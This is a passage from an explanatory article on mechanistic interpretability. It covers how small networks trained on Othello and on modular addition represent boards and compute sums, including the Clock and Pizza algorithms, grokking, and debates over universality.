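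The researchers then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. Illegal moves tended to produce unusually small changes. A randomly chosen illegal move produced a smaller change than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These results show that the activations contain information about legality, but they fit both a single model of the game and a set of local flipping rules, since a move that traps no discs would cause no flips under either. The study did not test whether the network uses the signal.

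In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide another way to separate the readings. They tested whether a network makes the same predictions after different openings that lead to the same board, and whether it can tell different boards apart. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. The version trained on championship games did badly, and it failed at once when the researchers forced it into unexpected legal moves. Li and colleagues had found that this version's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. The evidence for a coherent board therefore applies to the network trained on random games, not to every network that plays mostly legal moves.

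In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied how Othello networks learn new tasks. They gave every board a random label, trained the networks further on a few examples, and tested how the networks labelled other boards. A network that relied on the full board should distinguish two boards even if they allow the same next moves. The networks tended to group boards with the same next moves together, which suggests that the legal moves shape what they learn more than the complete position does.

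Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation for why a network trained on Othello represents the full board, and why it represents some squares less well than others. They trained such a network and compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that do not. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares better in every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but the network also represented the irrelevant squares.

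To find out why, the researchers repeated the network's training exactly and split each update to the weights by its source. The updates from predicting the immediate next move helped the network learn the squares relevant to that move, but had no clear effect on the others. Two indirect sources helped it learn the irrelevant squares. Attention heads can copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so information about a square that does not matter now can still help with a later prediction. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a square when it matters carries over to positions where it does not.

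## How was a small network found to add numbers as angles?

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. Adding hours on a clock works like ordinary addition, except that the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 80 + 50 = 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113.

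When Neel Nanda analyzed a small transformer trained on this task, he found that it placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. A programmer would instead add the numbers, then subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. A transformer could do something similar by representing each number as a distance along a line, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to a slide rule, and using some neurons to detect when the total reaches 113.

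### A network that generalised late

Nanda was trying to explain grokking, in which a network can memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then learn to get the new ones right without seeing any more data. Power, Burda and colleagues described and named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), having found it in small networks trained on simple calculations. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the OpenAI researchers discovered it after accidentally letting networks train for much longer than usual.

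Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and it had one logit for each answer from 0 to 112. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through them 40,000 times. The network soon got all of these pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes before rising to nearly 100%. Memorised answers could not have produced that rise, so the network must have learned some method of adding.

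### The clue in the weights

Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed that patterns inside the network repeated at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. The researchers measured this by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the network's embeddings. These are the vectors that represent the 113 numbers before any layer has changed them. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles over the 113 numbers, and there are 56 frequencies.

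Only six of the 56 frequencies contributed noticeably to the embeddings. All 56 would have contributed about equally if the embeddings had no periodic structure. The rest of the network made significant use of five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Individual components were periodic at these frequencies too. For example, the activation of one neuron repeated with frequency 42, and the pattern of one attention head with frequency 35.

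Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood them, then spent another week or two on the details. He said the method seemed natural in hindsight but was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", although he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had thought of it independently. Researchers' wrong expectation is less well documented here than for Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues had published the account that Nanda later revised.

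### From numbers to angles

On a 12-hour clock, each hour covers 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, this method doesn't require checking whether the sum has passed 12.

The network does the same with 113 positions. For each frequency *k*, one step from a number to the next turns through the angle

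*w = 2πk/p*

where *p* is the modulus, 113, and 2π is a full turn. With *k* = 14, each step covers about 44.6°, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle 14 times. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The embedding converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for *b*. The network does not have to learn cosines in general, because a table of 113 values is enough.
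2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these coordinates into those of *a + b*, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a + b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a + b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(*w*(*a + b − c*)) = cos(*w*(*a + b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a + b*)) sin(*wc*)
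   and add the result to the logit for *c*.

The second step is the hard one because the network has to multiply activations by each other. In the third step, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so the network only needs a weighted sum.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is *k*(*a + b − c*)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113, the number of turns is whole only if *a + b − c* is a multiple of 113. The right answer is the only *c* between 0 and 112 that satisfies this condition.

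Take 80 + 50 with *k* = 14. Leaving out full turns, 80 is at 328.1°, with coordinates (0.8494, −0.5278), and 50 is at 70.1°, with coordinates (0.3406, 0.9402). The identities give

cosine: 0.8494 × 0.3406 − (−0.5278) × 0.9402 = 0.786

sine: −0.5278 × 0.3406 + 0.8494 × 0.9402 = 0.619

This point is at 38.2°. So is the number 17, since 17 steps of 44.6° make two full turns plus 38.2°. The two angles cancel in the third step, so 17 gets the maximum score of 1.

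### Why the network uses several circles

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. Eight steps of 44.6° make nearly one full turn, so 25 lies right next to 17 on this circle and scores 0.998. Because the probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, a gap of 0.002 would leave 17 and 25 about equally likely.

Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The table shows the scores of four possible answers to 80 + 50, with all five frequencies counted equally.

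| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers 1 and 33 tie for second place. The five waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. The choice of frequencies seems largely arbitrary. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, each used the same method with its own set of three or four frequencies.

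### Testing the account

Waves in the weights do not prove that the network adds angles, so the researchers checked the later steps too. For *k* = 14, the quantity that the output weights read from the MLP layer was approximately

44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The first identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients nearly meet this requirement. A weighted sum of the five cosines from the third step also explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

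The strongest evidence came from ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the cosine and sine for each frequency. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

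There is less evidence for how the network multiplies. Two of the four attention heads do some of the multiplication. The weight that such a head gives to each number varies as a wave, and so does the information it copies, so scaling the information by the weight multiplies two waves. For the MLP layer, the researchers found that a simple formula with waves of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this describes the layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turns one into the other.

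That gap matters because a network can use a circle without adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's procedure the Clock algorithm and reported that similar networks use another one, the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

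### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the waves in *a + b* at the five frequencies are kept, so it shows how well the network would do with the circle method alone. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorised those pairs and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles.

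| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall | The circle method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Memorised answers disappear |

The network was therefore building the circle method for thousands of passes before its accuracy on new pairs improved. During that time, what it had memorised still distorted its answers to those pairs. The phases overlap somewhat, since restricted loss also fell a good deal in the last one. The researchers could not have used these measures to predict when the jump would come, because the measures depend on frequencies they identified in the finished network.

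The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that constantly shrinks all the weights. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the circle method needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar technique never went from memorising to generalising, and those trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately. Barez and colleagues report that this idea of two competing solutions also led to the successful prediction of ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on fewer examples.

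*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports traces of the method in networks that never generalised. These networks had no attention, learned from data with many wrong answers, and got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers measured where the waves in the weights peaked and built idealised networks with clean waves in the same positions, which got 95.8% right. The positions in the original networks must therefore have been roughly correct already, though the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves.

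The number of neurons involved can also change before the jump. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on sums modulo 31 and estimated how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer meaningfully influenced the next layer. With standard training, nearly all did when the network had just memorised its data, but only about 154 did by the end. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, about 254 stayed in use and the network still learned to add with waves, so adding this way does not require a small group of specialised neurons.

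### Why training leads to circles

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can perform modular addition. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer an explanation based on weight decay. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that a network will spread its possible answers as far apart as it can, which takes 96 dimensions for sums modulo 97, whereas a circle needs only two. By their calculation, the wider spread lowers the loss by an amount that stays small however many answers there are, while the extra penalty from weight decay grows with the number of answers. With enough weight decay, the circle is therefore the better solution.

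They also argue that the output weights form a circle first and then pull the embeddings into the same plane. Part of their proof assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane. The theory also describes only a single circle, so it does not explain why Nanda's network learned five.

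## Why do some networks that add on a circle not use the clock algorithm?

The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do some of this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what happens when attention can't do this. Earlier studies, including Nanda's, had suggested that networks trained on simple tasks learn familiar methods. Zhong's networks also placed numbers on circles, but some of them averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

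The researchers trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B was a standard transformer, much like Nanda's. In Model A, they gave every attention weight the same fixed value, so the heads could add vectors but not multiply them. Both networks learned to add correctly, and the embeddings formed nearly perfect circles in both. The embeddings alone gave no reason to suspect that the networks used different methods.

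(One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps the labels and calls Model A the typical Clock. The rest of the paper treats Model B as the Clock.)

### Two predictions that failed

The first prediction concerns gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when someone slightly changes each coordinate of an embedding. If *a* sits at the point (*a*ₓ, *a*ᵧ), and *b* and *c* at similar points, the Clock's logit for the answer *c* is

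(*a*ₓ*b*ₓ − *a*ᵧ*b*ᵧ) *c*ₓ + (*a*ₓ*b*ᵧ + *a*ᵧ*b*ₓ) *c*ᵧ

The gradient for *a* then has the angle *w*(*c − b*), and the gradient for *b* has the angle *w*(*c − a*). The two directions differ unless *a* and *b* are equal.

Zhong and colleagues measured what they call gradient symmetricity, the cosine similarity of the two gradients averaged over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. A perfect Clock would average about zero, because the angle between its gradients is *w*(*a − b*), which takes values all around the circle. Model B is therefore much closer to the Clock than Model A is, but doesn't match it exactly.

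Model A's design makes a high score almost inevitable. Its heads add the two embeddings, and nearly everything after that depends only on their sum, so the same small change to either embedding has nearly the same effect. The result confirms that attention does not multiply the embeddings in Model A, but it does not show what the MLP layer does with their sum.

The second prediction concerns the logit of the correct answer. The Clock's logit is cos(*w*(*a + b − c*)), which equals 1 for the correct answer to every sum, however far apart the two numbers are. In Model A, the correct logit clearly depended on *a − b*. The researchers measured this with a ratio they call distance irrelevance:

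distance irrelevance = (average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same *a − b*) / (spread among all pairs)

Here "spread" means standard deviation. A ratio of 0 means *a − b* completely determines the correct logit, and a ratio near 1 means *a − b* hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

### Averaging two points

A clock face shows how a network could add by averaging. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, while the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies toward 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the straight line from 3 to 9.

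Each answer has its own line through the centre. The midpoints closest to each line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza algorithm. A network can find the answer by working out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

In symbols, the midpoint of *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a − b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a + b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a + b*)/2))

The first factor sets the distance from the centre and depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The part in brackets gives the direction, at half the angle the Clock would compute, so the network has to double the angle. Doubling also gives the two opposite slices the same direction, because the half turn between them becomes a full turn.

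Doubling an angle exactly would again require multiplication, because cos 2*t* = cos² *t* − sin² *t*. But replacing the squares with absolute values comes close:

cos 2*t* ≈ |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17. An MLP layer whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values. One neuron can output *x* when *x* is positive, another can output −*x* when *x* is negative, and their sum is |*x*|.

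Zhong and colleagues give a simple version of the whole procedure. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), the network computes

α = |*x*| − |*y*|

β = (|*x + y*| − |*x − y*|) / √2

The second line does the same as the first with the axes turned by 45°. Together, α and β are approximately the coordinates of the answer on the circle, scaled by the distance factor. The logit for *c* is then

α cos(*wc*) + β sin(*wc*) ≈ |cos(*w*(*a − b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a + b − c*))

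This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that, like Model A's correct logits, shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The table shows the calculation for four pairs on the clock face, with 1 at 30°, 2 at 60° and so on.

| Pair | Correct answer | Midpoint | Distance factor | Logit of the correct answer | Highest logit of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | (0, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
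| 1 and 5 | 6 | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 7 and 11 | 6 | (0, −0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method fails for 1 and 7 because they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

The distance factor does not depend on the details of this version. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor cos(*w*(*a − b*)/2) if it treats both angles alike. They identify the Pizza algorithm by this pattern in the logits because many different arrangements of neurons can produce it.

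### How several circles cover for each other

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A mainly used three circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that are 26 apart, such as 0 and 26, are almost opposite on the first circle, where the formula gives a distance factor of only 0.03. The factors are 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so those circles can still supply the answer.

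The researchers tested this by reducing the embeddings to two dimensions that contained a single circle, a procedure they call circle isolation. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of *a − b*. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not vary with *a − b* even with only one.

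They also compared both formulas with all of Model A's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm than it may seem, because both formulas contain the term cos(*w*(*a + b − c*)). The Pizza formula's extra distance factor accounts for the difference.

Model A's three circles each had a companion with twice the frequency. Two points that are opposite on the main circle coincide on its companion, so the companion works best where the main circle fails. Its contribution to the logit for *c* is proportional to

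−cos(*w*(*a − b*)) × cos(*w*(*a + b − c*))

where *w* still belongs to the main circle. For opposite points, the first cosine is −1, so the correct answer gets the largest possible boost.

The companions mattered little in the finished network. Removing all three lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues do not explain why this is so much higher than the 91.4% with three circles. In another network with constant attention, removing one companion after 600 passes through the data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers suspect that companions form early to compensate for opposite points, and that weight decay later makes them less important.

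The distance factor still affects the logits even when a network uses a full set of circles. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised network in which the neurons square their inputs and use every possible frequency equally. Squaring turns the distance factor into cos²(*w*(*a − b*)/2), and multiplying this by cos(*w*(*a + b − c*)) produces extra waves that peak at 2*a* and 2*b*. The correct answer still has the highest logit, and its lead grows as the weights get larger. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the highest peak is at 11, and there are peaks half as high at 6 and 16.

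### When networks change from one method to the other

Models A and B differ only in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between. They replaced each head's table of attention weights, *M*, with a mixture:

*M′* = *αM* + (1 − *α*)*J*

Here *J* is a table of ones, and *α* is the attention rate, which is unrelated to the α in the Pizza formula. A rate of 0 gives Model A's constant attention, and a rate of 1 gives Model B's standard attention.

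Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates mostly used the Pizza algorithm and those with high rates mostly used the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and it happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks, whose vectors have more numbers and whose MLP layers have more neurons. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. They did not test this explanation separately.

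Networks with standard (full) attention do not always use the Clock. Following the trend to wider networks, the researchers trained transformers with full attention and a width of 1,024, eight times that of Model B. After several tries, they found one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another network with full attention, a pattern resembling the Pizza appeared early in training and then gradually faded. They also suggest that some networks are hybrids, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

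The two measures sometimes lead to different classifications of the same network. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers, instead of a sample of 100. They found that neither measure always separates networks with constant attention from networks with standard attention. Some overlap is expected if standard attention can also produce Pizzas, but they go further and conclude that the Clock and Pizza networks share one underlying algorithm, as do McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

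Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly had circular embeddings. The shares were 10%, 12% and 6% for networks with two, three and four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line, and some along a looping curve in three dimensions. The test for circles required the four main components of the embeddings to be almost perfect waves, so some of the rejected networks may have used a distorted version of a circular method. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

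In their experiments with networks that had no attention, the design mattered a lot. Networks that added the two embeddings and passed the sum through two layers of neurons usually appeared to use the Pizza algorithm. When a network placed the embeddings side by side in one longer vector and used a single layer of neurons, its embeddings were less often circular and its correct logits depended much less on *a − b*.

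### How the neurons double an angle

The simple version of the Pizza algorithm uses a few neatly arranged absolute values, but a trained network uses dozens of neurons per circle. Zhong and colleagues wrote out the formula for one circle in a network without attention, which used 44 neurons. As the midpoint turned through an angle *t*, the neurons' combined output closely followed 8 cos(2*t* + 2), whose angle changes twice as fast as the midpoint's. This confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but the reason they do so was not clear from the 44 sets of weights.

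Yip and colleagues found a pattern in such weights. They trained transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59 and studied one of them closely. Its 512 neurons worked on four circles, and most neurons responded mainly to one of them. Each neuron was most active when the midpoint lay in a particular direction, set by an angle *φ*. Its output weights formed a wave over the possible answers, and the shift of that wave was almost exactly 2*φ*. Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron therefore adds an amount proportional to

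ReLU(cos(*w*(*a + b*)/2 + *φ*)) × cos(*wc* + 2*φ*)

to the logit for *c*. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The neurons' angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, a simple form of numerical integration. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its angle determines the height, and the size of its weights determines the width. With infinitely many neurons, the total would equal an integral that Yip and colleagues could solve exactly:

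∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a + b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a + b − c*))

where *φ* runs once around the circle. The right-hand side has the same form as the Clock's logit, and putting the distance factor back gives the Pizza's.

The integral works because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds a part that repeats twice as fast. The output weights, which also turn twice as fast, pick out that part, so no single neuron has to double an angle. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports a more general pattern in networks with separate weights for the two inputs, where the angle of the output wave is the sum of the two input angles. This sum is double the input angle when the two are equal.

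He and colleagues found direct evidence that the absolute value does the work. ReLU is the average of two simpler functions:

ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + |*x*|) / 2

A network trained with ReLU on sums modulo 23 still got every sum right when ReLU was replaced with |*x*| or *x*², without retraining. With *x* alone, its accuracy fell to 4.1%, and with *x*³ to 3.6%, about what guessing would give. When the neurons' angles are spread evenly, the contributions from *x* cancel and those from |*x*| remain.

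Yip and colleagues measured how closely a finite number of neurons approximates the integral for every possible sum. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the circle. They also proved an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. This limit was much looser, between 48% and 70%, partly because they could not fully account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. It is still below 100%, the error from assuming that the neurons contribute nothing, so the explanation captures something real about the weights.

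In 100 of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, except for neurons dominated by a constant. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the measured errors were all below 10% for 295 of the circles.

Yip and colleagues found a result that seemed to contradict this account. They had chosen a design that should produce Pizzas, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. When they kept only the |*x*| half of ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

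This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker second wave, at twice their main frequency. It adds a term of the same form as the one from Zhong's companion circles, which is largest when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. If this term is a quarter as strong as the main one, the combined factor rises from 0 to 0.25 for opposite numbers and falls from 1 to 0.75 for identical numbers. The correct logit then varies less with the distance between the inputs, as it would in a Clock, so a network that averages points can produce logits that look as if it had added angles.

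## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic learn one algorithm?

Working out how one small network adds can take weeks, so researchers would like the answer to hold for other networks too. According to the universality hypothesis, it often will, because networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Early support came from image networks, many of which contain neurons that detect curves. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis is true, lessons from tiny networks carry over to the large ones people use, but that otherwise researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work on large networks directly.

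Results on modular addition seemed to count against universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had found both Clocks and Pizzas in networks trained on it. Networks also differed in how many frequencies they used. Nanda's transformers used only a handful, while networks with one layer of neurons and no learned embeddings used every possible frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues write that by then the hypothesis "appeared untenable". They argue that the differences are more superficial than they seem, as do Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, whose team shares several members with theirs.

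### Finding the answer by intersecting sets

McCracken and colleagues base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about division. Take addition modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. Every number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders on division by 7 and by 13, so one can add the remainders separately and then find the number that fits both. For 50 + 51:

1. On division by 7, the two numbers leave 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
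2. On division by 13, they leave 11 and 12. These add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
3. Only 10 is on both lists, and 50 + 51 is indeed 10 more than 91.

Mathematicians call each list of candidates a coset. A neuron can pick out one coset with a wave. A wave of frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same height at 3, 10, 17 and the rest of the first list.

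The researchers first guessed that networks would use the theorem itself whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Early results seemed to support this, because networks trained on such moduli tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one of these frequencies, along with others that did not divide the modulus, and neurons behaved alike whichever kind of frequency they used. The theorem also can't explain how networks add modulo a prime such as 113, which can't be split into smaller factors.

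McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the definition of a coset. On the circle with frequency 14 in Nanda's network, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, which are eight away in either direction, followed by 1 and 33. A neuron tuned to 17 responds most strongly to 17 and slightly less to these neighbours. The researchers call a set like this, with members a fixed step apart, an approximate coset. With frequency 35, the step is 42 and the corresponding set is 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101, which shares only 17 with the first set.

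Real neurons are less selective. A wave is positive over half of its circle, so the sets are large and have blurred edges, and the network adds up scores, whereas the theorem intersects lists. The numbers 17 and 33 are only two places apart on the first circle and five on the second, so those circles barely separate them, but they are 22 places apart on the circle with frequency 41.

The theorem splits a modulus *n* into at most about log *n* parts. McCracken and colleagues proved that a similar number of frequencies is enough for the approximate method, even if they are chosen at random. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies and counts them equally, so that the correct answer scores *m*. With probability at least *ρ*, it beats every wrong answer by more than *δm* if

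*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

With a modulus of 113, a network needs four frequencies for an even chance (*ρ* = 0.5) that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least a tenth of its own value (*δ* = 0.1). It needs only eight if the modulus is a hundred times larger.

In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. This held for transformers with constant or standard attention and for networks without attention. The networks that use every frequency are an exception, but they switched to a few when the researchers added either a second layer or learned embeddings. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

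Researchers also replaced neurons with fitted waves. In networks without attention, up to four layers deep, replacing every neuron with a sum of waves in *a* and waves in *b* did not reduce accuracy. Transformers also needed waves in *a + b*, but mainly after the first layer.

The account covers so many networks partly because its definition of an approximate coset is broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies it. Showing that networks intersect approximate cosets therefore mostly shows that their neurons follow waves at a few frequencies, which Nanda and Zhong had already reported. The prediction about log *n* frequencies and the preference for exact cosets where they exist go further. Not all other researchers have adopted the merger. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists angle addition, the Pizza and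 the approximate theorem as separate algorithms.

### A disc or a torus, but no Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared Clocks and Pizzas more directly, by looking at what the first layer of neurons computes before ReLU removes the negative values. McCracken's team had found that a sum of two waves, one for each input, describes these neurons well:

cos(*wa + φ*) + cos(*wb + ψ*)

The angles *φ* and *ψ* set where each wave peaks. If they are equal, the formula becomes

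(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*

Only *φ* differs between neurons for the same circle, so together they carry just two numbers, the sums in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between *a* and *b*. They fill a disc when plotted for every pair of inputs, as in the Pizza algorithm.

If *φ* and *ψ* are unrelated, the neurons carry four numbers, the cosine and sine of each input's angle. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives *a* and the other gives *b*. A Clock would need the cosine and sine of *w*(*a + b*) at this stage, and adding a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* cannot produce them.

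The researchers compared four kinds of network trained to add modulo 59. Two were Zhong's transformers, one with constant attention and one with standard attention. The other two had no attention. One of these added the embeddings of the two inputs, and the other placed them side by side. For each circle, they looked for the directions in which the neurons' values varied most. In the transformers and the network that added embeddings, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The side-by-side network needed four directions, each with about a quarter of the variation, as a torus requires.

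For the standard transformer in this comparison, the researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock from the original project's code. Its disc looked almost the same as the published Pizza's.

To see whether this was typical, they trained many more networks and recorded which pair (*a*, *b*) each neuron responded to most strongly. If a neuron's two waves have equal angles, that pair lies on the line *a = b*. They also repeated the analysis using the centre of each neuron's responses, which is less sensitive to noise. The appendices give the sample as 703 networks of each kind, although the main text seems to give 703 as the total.

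The table shows how far apart the resulting distributions were, using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions.

| Networks compared | Strongest response | Centre of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and standard attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Side-by-side embeddings and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
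| Side-by-side embeddings and standard attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

(A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly smaller distances between the two transformers, 0.024 and 0.018.)

The two transformers are by far the closest pair, though the difference between them is still statistically significant. If standard attention led to a different algorithm, as Zhong proposed, the difference should be much larger.

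However, the claim that the Clock never occurs in practice is a little too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention in an appendix that some first-layer neurons in standard transformers also carry a wave in *a + b*, which they describe as a weak effect on top of the disc. Attention must have done some multiplication to produce this wave, as Nanda had found it doing in two of the four heads.

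Nanda's own evidence does not show where the multiplication took place. The formula that nearly matched the trigonometric identity described what the output weights received from the neurons, and by that stage a network using the Pizza algorithm has also produced waves in *a + b*.

### What the two old measures pick up

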